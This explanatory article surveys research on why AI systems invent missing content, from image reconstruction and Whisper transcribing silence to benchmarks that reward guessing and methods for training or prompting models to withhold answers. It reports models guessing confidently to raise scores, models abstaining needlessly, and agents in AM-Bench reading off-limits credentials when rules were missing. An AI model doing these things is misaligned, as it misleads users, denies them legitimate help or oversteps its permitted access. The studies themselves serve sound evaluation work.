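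In the two-pixel case, suppose the network predicts (2, 10), which averages 6. The program keeps the difference between the pixels but resets their average to the measured value of 5, giving (1, 9). If the data have no noise, the finished image fits them exactly, but the difference of 8 came from the network. If the true image was (4, 6), the result is wrong even though it matches the measurement. A summary of the diary has the same weakness if it contradicts none of the surviving entries but invents one for Thursday.

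A second approach is to run the model several times from different noise. It might return (4, 6), (1, 9) and (7, 3), and the user learns much more from all three than from any one of them. An *uncertainty map* combines such results into one picture by colouring each pixel according to how much it varies. Iagaru and colleagues' theorem applies only when the answers hardly vary, so returning varied answers also avoids it.

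But the map shows how much the model's answers differ from one another, which may not be how far they are from the truth. If the training images rarely contained strong contrasts, all the samples may fall close to (5, 5), and the map will show little uncertainty even when the truth is (1, 9). *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which methods that produced equally good images gave very different variances. The paper recommends separating the ambiguity that any model would face given the same measurement from the errors of a particular model.

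*Conformal* methods offer a statistical guarantee by testing the model on images with known originals. Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, use such a method to mark which parts of an enlarged photograph a user can trust. The user sets a limit on the error. The program then enlarges small versions of high-resolution photographs and compares the results with the originals. It chooses a cut-off on an uncertainty score so that the worst error inside the trusted area, averaged over the photographs, stays within the limit. For a new photograph, it marks as trusted only the pixels that meet the cut-off.

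The guarantee holds for any model and any uncertainty score, though with a poor score less of the picture is marked as trustworthy. The limit applies to the average over many images, so a particular photograph can exceed it. The guarantee also assumes that new photographs resemble the test photographs and that the model was not trained on the test photographs. If 100 of 200 test photographs were in the training data, the guaranteed limit would roughly double. When Adame and colleagues used human judgments of what counts as a difference, the program correctly marked large areas as untrustworthy, since those areas did differ from the originals.

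Researchers have adapted the idea to medicine. *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution* (2026) uses masks to mark likely failures in enlarged endoscopy images. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) constructs a set of CT images compatible with the scan at a chosen confidence level. An image outside the set very probably contains a hallucination, but an image inside it may still show artifacts.

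None of these methods can recover the unmeasured part, because they all work from the same measurement and a prior. Data consistency preserves what the scanner recorded, and maps and masks show where the rest may be unreliable. If a mask covers a possible tumour, the doctor knows not to rely on that area but still cannot tell whether there is a tumour.

Iagaru and colleagues propose a way to check a single suspicious detail. If a radiologist doubts a cyst in a reconstructed scan, for example, they replace it with healthy tissue from another image, and a program keeps only the part of that change in the null space. If the edited scan still looks realistic, the data fit a patient without the cyst just as well, so they don't support the cyst. If the edit looks badly distorted, the measurement does constrain that detail. The method needs an exact linear description of the scanner, and someone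 has to judge whether the edited scan looks realistic.

### Objects that appear where one was removed

Photo-editing software lets a user mark an unwanted object, such as a parked car, and ask for the empty street behind it. The camera never recorded that part of the street, so the model must fill it in, as the user asked. The removal fails when the model paints a different car in the same place.

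The cause is how developers train *inpainting* models, which fill a marked region of an image. As *OmniPaint* (2025) explains, standard inpainting aims to match the original image, including whatever was in the hidden region. If that region often contained an object, a model learns to put one there, so it is likely to fill a car-shaped hole beside a kerb with a new car, even when the user wanted the car removed. *OmniEraser* (2025) reports that methods which ignore the original contents of the marked region tend to generate a new object that fits the region's shape. *EraseLoRA* (2025) also attributes invented objects to training models to produce completions that suit the surroundings.

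*ControlFill* (2025) notes that asking for an empty background with prompts such as "background" or "no objects" sometimes still produces an object, and that naming something visible outside the marked region can work better. Its model instead learns two special prompts during training, one for creating an object and one for extending the background. Image models also have trouble with requests to leave something out in tasks other than photo editing.

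Other remedies change what the model receives. Earlier methods blanked out the unwanted object before filling the hole, whereas *SmartEraser* (2025) leaves it visible to show the model what to remove. *OmniEraser* supplies the object and the background as separate inputs. *EraseLoRA* uses a second model to find other objects in the picture and excludes them from the material used to fill the hole. *OSOR* (2026) trains a model specifically for removal, on 280,000 image pairs, and reports better quality than the seven methods it compares against.

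*SmartEraser* describes new objects as occasional, so models don't always fail this way. The remedies suggest that the failure depends on the training target, which developers can change. They have trained models to fill the gap with an empty street instead of another car, but the model still invents the street.

### Words in silent audio

Speech recognition allows a stricter test than photograph completion, where the missing patch did show something. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that when a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so any text counts as invented.

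Most of the evidence concerns Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran each segment through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They then hand-checked the segments where the two transcripts differed and Whisper had produced more words than the person spoke.

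The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added an instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. About 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example by describing violence, inventing illnesses or relationships for people, or directing readers to websites. The method would miss any invention that appeared identically in both transcripts, so the true rate in these recordings was probably higher.

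Inventions were more common for people whose recordings contained a larger share of time without speech. Long pauses are a common symptom of aphasia, so people who have difficulty speaking were more likely to have false words attributed to them.

Later experiments support the link with pauses. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) took speech that Whisper transcribed correctly and added non-speech sounds before it, after it or both. They detected invented or repeated text in 0.3% of files with one-second additions and in 44.5% with 30-second additions. When they added silence of various lengths instead, the rate was 17.1%.

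They also ran Whisper on 301,317 files without any speech, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" a tenth. The researchers trace such phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. Shortening or lengthening a sound usually changed the words, which suggests that Whisper was not simply mistaking the sound for particular words. Like the invented birthplace on the staff card, the text came largely from the prior.

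One effective fix is a separate program that detects speech and removes everything else before Whisper starts. In a test by Barański and colleagues on speech mixed with other sounds, this reduced detected inventions from 21.3% to 0.2%. Another fix deletes known invented phrases afterwards, but the researchers had to leave "thank you", Whisper's most common invention, off the list because people also say it.

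Other researchers have modified Whisper itself. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a version with more accurate word timings, produced no harmful inventions on the recordings from Koenecke and colleagues' study, though it repeated text on ten of them. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) looks for the source of the inventions by switching off individual components in the half of the network that produces text and measuring how their rate changes.

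*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) argues that the half of Whisper that produces text is a language model, so it relies on its prior when the audio provides little evidence. Zolkepli writes that "Silence is not a token it can emit," but it can end the transcript immediately, and training can make that more likely. He compared the original Whisper with his own retrained version and with a Malay version whose developers had added audio without speech to its training.

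| Model | Words on silence (42 clips) | Words on real audio without speech (4,421 clips) | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (large-v3) | 61.9% | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| Malay version | 16.7% | 8.5% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version | 2.4% | 47.8% | 82.7% |

The Malay version invents much less on real audio, but it also misses most of the phrases that people might actually say, because it has learned to write less whether or not anyone is speaking. Zolkepli therefore trained his version on both silence and synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so that it would learn when "thanks for watching" is correct. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included these recordings, including them reduced inventions on real audio in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

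The 99.9% figure comes from clips that Zolkepli collected by looking for audio on which Whisper had already failed, so it does not mean that Whisper invents words in nearly every silent recording. The silence figures come from only 42 clips, so 2.4% is a single clip. The retraining also made Whisper somewhat worse at ordinary transcription. Its word error rate on a standard English test rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from about 31% to 40%.

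## The view that training rewards guessing

According to the second view, most training rewards guessing. Whisper wrote far fewer words for silent recordings after Zolkepli retrained it, so how often a model fills gaps depends partly on what its training rewards.

### How grading makes guessing pay

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing has a higher expected score than leaving a blank whenever p is above zero, even if the guess is a random date for a stranger's birthday.

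Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it guessed three different dates, all wrong.

They also checked how ten popular *benchmarks*, the standard tests developers use to compare models, treat "I don't know". Nine mark answers right or wrong and give "I don't know" no credit. The tenth, WildBench, can give it partial credit but may still rank it below a fair answer that contains made-up details. If two models have the same knowledge but only one guesses when unsure, the guesser will score higher under right-or-wrong marking, and a developer choosing by score will keep it. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that more hallucination tests will help much, because a model that does well on those will still lose points on the other benchmarks. They want to change how the main benchmarks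 are marked.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The formula comes from requiring that a guess made with confidence of exactly t should break even. If an error costs c points, the expected score of a guess is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Setting this to zero at p = t gives c = t/(1 − t). Guessing then gains points on average when p is above t and loses points when p is below it.

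For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The paper gives 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match its formula. A guess made at 60% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, instead of +0.6 under the usual marking, so saying "I don't know" is better. The table gives expected scores for guesses at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | 60% confident | 70% confident | 90% confident |
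|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual marking) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −2.0 | 0 |

Earlier versions of the American SAT penalized wrong answers, as have several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the benchmark should tell the model the threshold. Otherwise, whether a cautious or a bold model does better depends on the hidden penalty, so developers have no agreed target. With a stated threshold t, the best policy is always to answer only when confidence exceeds t. They call this *behavioral calibration*, and a tester can check it by comparing a model's accuracy and errors at several thresholds. More recently, Kalai and colleagues have called such tests "open rubric" evaluations.

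However, the remedy rewards truth rather than faithfulness. In the diary example, "went to work" had a 70% chance of being right, so guessing would raise the expected score at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. If the diarist had worked on all the other Thursdays in ten years, a model could reasonably be 95% confident, and guessing would raise the expected score at every threshold in the table. The diary would still have no entry for that day, so a test of faithfulness needs Mohammadi's rule that even true additions are errors.

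### What happens to withholding during training

The exam argument shows what kind of model a developer would end up with by chasing scores. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested what 20 models actually do on 20 datasets, which include more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some depend on opinion or on recent events. Others are *underspecified*, meaning they lack information needed for an answer. For example, a dog owner states the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

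For three of the datasets, the researchers took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. A second language model judged whether each reply withheld an answer, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model withheld an answer. The judge counted caveats and partial answers as withholding, so the test is more lenient than Mohammadi's.

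Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Average recall barely changed across versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). This counts against the hope that better prediction alone will teach models when to stop.

*Reasoning models*, which developers train to write out their working before they answer, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that withholding fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects this training targets. When the researchers let one of the two, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its withholding stayed flat or fell. The models often made up the missing facts. But the 24% average comes from only two pairs of models,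 and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

More direct evidence about the cause comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. In the first stage, the model imitates sample answers. In the second, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. In the third, it is rewarded for correct answers on tasks that a program can check. The first two stages generally improved withholding, and the third reduced it. The third stage also most resembles the exam, since a checker that looks only for the right answer gives no credit for "I don't know". Kirichenko and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and one family of models can't settle it, but withholding declined at the stage where the view predicts it would.

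The one exception was questions with an underspecified context, where withholding got worse from the first stage on. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the sample answers covered few such questions. That also fits the view, because a model that rarely sees examples of asking for a missing detail is unlikely to learn to do it.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer tests have found similar problems. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions were better at answering than at withholding an answer, while the ordinary versions were better at withholding. This difference came mainly from four of the six pairs. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models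 can register that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to say so.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The five models, of which GPT-5 was the newest, varied widely, and some kept choosing wrong options with high confidence. The test is a little unfair, since the patient descriptions were still complete and only the right option was missing.

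### Training a model to withhold

If rewards cause guessing, different rewards should reduce it. The most direct method is to collect questions that the model gets wrong or that nobody could answer, pair them with replies such as "I don't know" or "How much does the dog weigh?", and train the model to imitate those replies. Hu and colleagues warn that the examples must suit the particular model, or it will learn to withhold things it knows.

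Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of sample replies. The model tries a question several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Kalai and colleagues recommend giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

Suppose a model attempts a question ten times. One answer is right, eight are wrong and one is "I don't know". A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the reward for each attempt with the group's average. The table shows the difference from that average before GRPO rescales it.

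| Attempt | Right-or-wrong reward | Difference from average | Three-way reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1 attempt) | 1 | +0.9 | 1 | +1.7 |
| "I don't know" (1 attempt) | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong (8 attempts) | 0 | −0.1 | −1 | −0.3 |

Training with right-or-wrong rewards discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer, while training with three-way rewards encourages "I don't know". But if none of the ten attempts had been "I don't know", there would have been no such answer to reward. This is one reason to start with examples and use reinforcement learning afterwards.

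Calibrated reinforcement learning also rewards a model for accurately judging how likely its answers are to be right. The model gives a confidence q with each answer and loses (q − a)² points, where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model loses 0.4 points on average by claiming 100% confidence and 0.24 by claiming 60%, which is the lowest possible average loss. A developer can then have the system withhold every answer below a chosen confidence. Alternatively, the developer can state a different threshold with each training question and apply Kalai and colleagues' penalty, so that the model learns to adjust to the stated threshold.

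All of these scores depend on knowing whether an answer is true. When developers create the gap themselves by deleting part of a problem, they know that the model should withhold an answer, and they can give full credit when it does.

### Rewarding a model for stopping early

Tsvilodub and colleagues used that approach in September 2026 and added a reward for efficiency. They first studied people, recruiting 126 participants and analysing data from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant judged whether mathematics and common-sense questions were answerable, then either answered them or explained what was missing. People recognized unanswerable questions more often than chance, though less reliably than answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both kinds.

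The reasoning models were worse than people at withholding an answer. Their chains of reasoning were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably longer, even though the models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of the chain. Much of the rest was probably wasted, and some of it filled in the missing information. For example, when a problem omitted the number of students on a campus, a model might assume "a common number" and continue the calculation.

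The researchers designed a reward, which they call SURE, to make models stop sooner:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here a is 1 if the model answers an answerable question correctly or withholds an answer to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The chain has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention that information is missing. A separate language model finds that sentence.

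Suppose a model notices a gap in sentence 10, reasons on to sentence 40 and then withholds an answer. It earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. If it withholds at sentence 12 instead, it earns about 0.92. If it invents an answer at sentence 40, it earns 0.125. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, which would increase k. The researchers checked for this and found that the chains got shorter while k stayed about the same or fell.

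They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. For comparison, they trained the same models with two other rewards, one for correctness alone and one that also penalized length in general. Under both, withholding an answer to an unanswerable question counted as correct.

| Reward used in training | Average reasoning length, unanswerable questions | Average reasoning length, answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
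|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 tokens | 1,055 tokens | – |
| Correctness alone | 1,170 tokens | 1,068 tokens | −2 points |
| Correctness and general length penalty | 243 tokens | 275 tokens | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 tokens | 689 tokens | −3 points |

All three rewards made the models withhold answers more often when they should. SURE's average gain was 14.7% according to the paper's abstract, and its average gain in recall was 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1 according to the results section. SURE also shortened the reasoning by 44% overall. The general length penalty shortened it far more but made the models noticeably worse at questions they could have answered. Models trained with SURE also kept more of their ability to reason at length when told in a prompt that the task was very important.

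The paper's title attributes the improvement in withholding to efficient reasoning. But rewarding correctness alone also improved withholding, with hardly any change in the length of reasoning and the smallest loss of accuracy. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving credit for withholding, and efficiency may be a separate benefit. Either explanation supports the view that training rewards guessing, because changing the reward changed the behaviour within the same models.

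The study tested only small models, and the test questions, though new to the models, came from the same two collections as the training questions. Every model's prompt also included a warning that information might be missing, which most users would not think to add.

### How often leading models guess in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes current figures for much larger models from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain that they designed the test to penalize wrong guesses because most benchmarks reward guessing. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and withheld answers count as zero. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, this is a penalty of 1, or a threshold of 0.5.

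The test also reports a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of withholding one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting.

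Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, at 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. So out of 100 questions, it gets about 12 wrong and leaves about 9 unanswered or only partly answered. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 12/21, or 57%.

The 57% rate means that when Fable 5.2 fails to give a correct answer, it is more likely to give a wrong one than to admit ignorance. It is wrong on about 12% of all questions, and not all of these errors are reckless guesses. With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated model trying to maximize its score would make some errors.

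At the other extreme, Artificial Analysis lists rates of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. At its top setting, Carbon comes close behind GPT-6.2 Astra in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking. If prediction alone fixed the rate of guessing, models of similar ability should not differ this much, so the gap between 4% and 59% supports the view that training matters. The figures don't show what Google did differently, or how many correct answers its models withhold to keep the rate so low.

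Leading models have improved quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models had net scores only slightly above 0. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 a net score of 20 and an accuracy of 57%, which imply a hallucination rate of about 86%. The current version of the test omits questions that had become too easy, so the older and newer rates are not strictly comparable.

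AA-Omniscience measures how models handle gaps in what they learned, and it gives them no document to work from. A model that does well on it could still invent a Thursday entry for a diary that has none.

### Obstacles to changing the rewards

A model can avoid every penalty by refusing to answer. On an earlier version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis found the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. The net score accounts for this, since a model that never answers scores 0, far below Fable 5.2. It is harder to rule out a model refusing only some questions needlessly, and Claude Sonnet 4's needless abstentions in *LIT-RAGBench* show that capable models are prone to this. Still, the models in AbstentionBench rarely abstained when they should have answered, so they had room to become more cautious. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that such caution lowered accuracy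 by two or three points, at least when they didn't also penalize length in general.

Users may also prefer complete answers. Someone who asks two chatbots about a birthplace can see that only one answered, but usually can't tell that it guessed. A company that trains on users' ratings could therefore reward invention even if it fixed its benchmarks. The evidence from Tülu 3 is mildly reassuring, because learning from comparisons between answers made the model better at withholding answers on most kinds of question. But the comparisons in a training set may not match what paying customers choose.

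What people like can also differ from what helps them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) notes that people who go to court without a lawyer often leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. It cites an earlier experiment in which language models assumed the missing details without saying so in 41.1% of underspecified requests. A lawyer might spot such an assumption, but a tenant facing eviction probably wouldn't. For such users, a clarifying question is more useful than a complete answer, even if it is less satisfying at the time.

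Leaderboards have only partly changed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows that AA-Omniscience is now one of nine tests in the company's main index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as retired tests. Kalai and colleagues criticized versions of both for giving no credit to "I don't know". Yet the index's top two models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both have hallucination rates above 50%, so a developer can still reach the top without solving the problem.

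Where the old marking survives, a model can lose many points by declining to answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18%, the second highest, when another Claude model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, but it fell to 55.56%, in 94th place, when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures. Fable 5 refused because of Anthropic's safety policies, not because it lacked an answer, but a model that admitted ignorance as often would have lost as many points.

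A model that learns to withhold answers for one kind of gap may not do so for another, which is the most serious difficulty for anyone working with incomplete sources. Tülu 3's first stage of training improved withholding on most kinds of question but worsened it on underspecified contexts. In AbstentionBench, more accurate models withheld more on incomplete mathematics problems but less on questions about events after their training. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their theory. If a user asks about "phones" and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones does not count as an error, because nothing in the question shows that it is one. Threshold marking therefore gives a model no reason to ask which kind the user meant.

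Tsvilodub and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not transfer to other domains, prompts or types of task. Many of their training problems were school mathematics with one number removed, which made them impossible to solve. A model can still summarise the diary without Thursday's page, so training on those problems may not teach it to treat the missing page as a reason to stop.

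## The view that clear instructions and system design are enough

Retraining a model takes data, money and access to the model itself, which most users don't have. People who hold the third view think users rarely need to retrain. They regard gap-filling as a model's default behavior when it has no instructions on how to use its source, and they think a clear instruction will often stop it. Where an instruction fails, a developer can build a system around the model that blocks unsupported claims.

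### One added instruction

The most direct evidence for this view comes from the pilot study Mohammadi ran in November 2026. It uses five three-part questions about UK immigration, international education and software tools. One asks about tuition fees for a master's degree, the cost of living and whether the student may work part-time. The model also receives a short package of reference material, which may cover only some of the parts.

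Mohammadi paired each question with six packages. Three cover a single part, one covers the first two parts, one covers the first and third, and one covers everything. That makes 30 cases, with 50 parts that the material covers and 40 that it doesn't. He wrote the partial packages so that their gaps would be tempting to fill. One includes the facts that a visa applicant pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same right to healthcare as the applicant, but not what the surcharge pays for. A reader could easily conclude that the whole family gets free treatment, which the material doesn't establish.

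Mohammadi tested two small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, five times each on every case. The default prompt only introduced the package as reference material. The other version added "Answer only from the reference material above" and an instruction to point out any part that the material did not cover. A second copy of Haiku then judged every part of every answer.

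| | Haiku, default | Haiku, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims on uncovered parts | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Unsupported claims added to covered parts | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Needless withholding on covered parts | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

Both conditions used the same models, so the default rates do not measure an inability to hold back. The result is compatible with the view that gap-filling is built into prediction, because the instruction becomes part of the text the model continues and makes "the material does not cover this" a more likely continuation. But it suggests that changing the prompt can achieve much of what others hope to get by training models to hold back.

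The instruction also did not specify which part was missing, so the relative with the diary could use the instruction without having noticed that Thursday's entry is gone.

### Strengthening, and the trouble with measuring it

The instructed models rarely added new facts. Most of their remaining errors made a claim stronger than it was in the source, often because the model had reduced a qualified statement to a yes or no. According to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model asked whether bots were allowed answered "No". The material also stated that most programmes require an English test score of 6.5, and a model gave 6.5 as the score needed. An applicant with a lower score might not apply to a programme that would have accepted that score.

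These errors are hard to count. When Mohammadi had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same answers, the rate of claims added to covered parts under the instruction rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. The rates for uncovered parts barely changed, to 2% for Haiku and 9% for Llama, so the main result held.

The second judge did not confirm the difference that the first judge found between the two models. In the default condition, the first judge found that Haiku handled 54% of parts correctly and Llama 44%. The second judge's figures were 30% and 32%, too close to rank the models.

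Mohammadi also labelled samples of 30 parts himself without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the last round he agreed with Haiku on 20 parts and with Sonnet on 22. Most disagreements were over whether an answer had added something to the material, and on rereading he found that some of the mistakes were his own. People and models can both tell an answer from a refusal, but they struggle to tell a close paraphrase from a slight exaggeration.

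Standard software can make the problem worse by penalizing responses that say what a source leaves out. A widely used tool called RAGAS scores faithfulness as the share of a response's statements that the source supports. If a response makes two supported statements and adds, "The material does not give the cost of living," it scores 2/3, because the source contains no such sentence. A response that invents a figure for the cost of living also scores 2/3, and one that ignores that part of the question scores 2/2. When Mohammadi ran RAGAS on 20 responses, all of them scored below full marks, including five that he considered free of unsupported claims. A developer who chose prompts by this score would select against telling readers what information is missing, which is the most helpful form of withholding.

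The pilot is small. One person wrote all the cases, marking rules and hand labels, and both judges belong to the same family of models. Haiku's results were near-perfect, so the test can't distinguish between stronger models. The drop from 71% to 0% is too large for these limitations to explain, but readers shouldn't expect exactly 0% with other material.

### When the source itself is wrong

An instruction to stay within the source does not protect against a bad source. Setiawan (2026) tested this in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, giving three small models questions that came with five passages. In the "missing" version, all five passages were on the topic but none contained the answer. In the "misleading" version, four passages lacked the answer, and Setiawan changed the answer in the fifth to a plausible wrong one. For instance, a passage about the singer Tami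 Lynn became a passage about Anne Archer.

Models instructed to abstain answered at most 3% of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% on average when the evidence was misleading. With misleading evidence, the rate ranged from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and question set. The table compares this instruction with four alternatives.

| Method | Answered despite misleading evidence | Answered with good evidence |
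|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain if the evidence is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| The same, after reasoning step by step | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Comparison with the model's answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check for passages that contradict the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

When given misleading passages, the instructed models repeated the planted name in about 63% of their answers and gave the right one in 3%. An answer that repeats the planted name is false but faithful to its source. If somebody had slipped a forged Thursday page into the diary, a model that reported the page's contents would be doing what the relative had asked. Much of Setiawan's result is therefore evidence that instructions fail to prevent falsehoods, not that they fail to prevent gap-filling.

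The remaining third of the answers matched neither name. They account for roughly 14% of the questions, well above the 3% when evidence was missing. Some may be garbled versions of the planted name, but the figure suggests a source that looks complete also makes other unsupported answers more likely.

The last two methods in the table are system checks in which the model also answers the question without any passages. If it answers confidently, the system compares that answer with the source. These checks are much safer against planted names but discard many good answers. They also use the model's prior to overrule the source, which is backwards for many records. A diary is valuable partly because it contains things nobody would have guessed, and such a check is most likely to reject those entries.

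Setiawan describes both checks as diagnostic tools, not remedies, and tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may be better at noticing that a passage is suspicious.

### When nobody states the rule

Sometimes the instructions themselves are incomplete. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AM-Bench* using *agents*, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. For each of 48 tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a directory, they wrote a complete version and others in which the goal, the background information or the rules were vague or missing. They tested five models in four *harnesses*, the programs that pass information and tools to a model, for a total of 20,160 runs.

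| Rules in the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The top row is good evidence for the view, since agents almost always followed clearly stated rules. When the rules were missing, agents finished just as many tasks but broke a rule in every one they finished. For example, an agent might set the permissions correctly after reading credentials that were off limits.

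An agent can ask before it opens a file of credentials, which weakens the objection that it is unfair to fail an agent for breaking a rule it never received, using tools the researchers supplied. But these agents seldom asked about anything. In three of the harnesses they requested clarification in about 9–11% of the runs with incomplete instructions, and in the fourth in 27%. Nobody answered these requests, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking by giving each run that asked the average result of the same system with full instructions. The estimated benefit was smaller when rules were missing, since nothing stops an agent that lacks a rule, while an agent without a goal has trouble continuing. The share of runs that succeeded rose from 0% to only 3.2% when the rules were missing, and from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing.

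Mohammadi's instruction works for gaps that the user hasn't noticed because it covers all of them at once. But a rule about particular content has to be stated separately. If the diarist's family does not want her illness mentioned, somebody has to say so, and the model may still not obey.

The choice of harness also mattered, but its effect differed between models. Switching from one harness to another raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success with incomplete instructions by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A design that works with one model therefore needs testing again with another.

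### Quotation, citation and placeholders

Some designs rely less on the model following instructions because they limit what can reach the reader. The strictest design allows only quotations. The model picks passages from the source, and an ordinary program rejects any that don't appear there word for word. It would reject "On Thursday she went to work" because those words aren't in the diary. The program doesn't judge meaning, so it can't be lenient in the way that Mohammadi's first judge was.

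An exact quotation can still mislead. If the diarist wrote "I walk to work most days", quoting only "I walk to work" drops the qualifier. A system can reduce this risk by quoting only whole sentences or entries, but the summary will be longer and clumsier. The search also cannot detect a forgery, since the planted name in Setiawan's passages matches the text exactly.

Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, takes this approach about as far as it can go. The foundation films survivors of the Holocaust and other atrocities, each answering hundreds of questions. When a visitor asks a question aloud, the system plays the recorded answer that fits it best. If nothing fits, it can play a clip in which the survivor declines to answer or asks for another question. The software does not generate sentences, so it cannot attribute to survivors words they never said.

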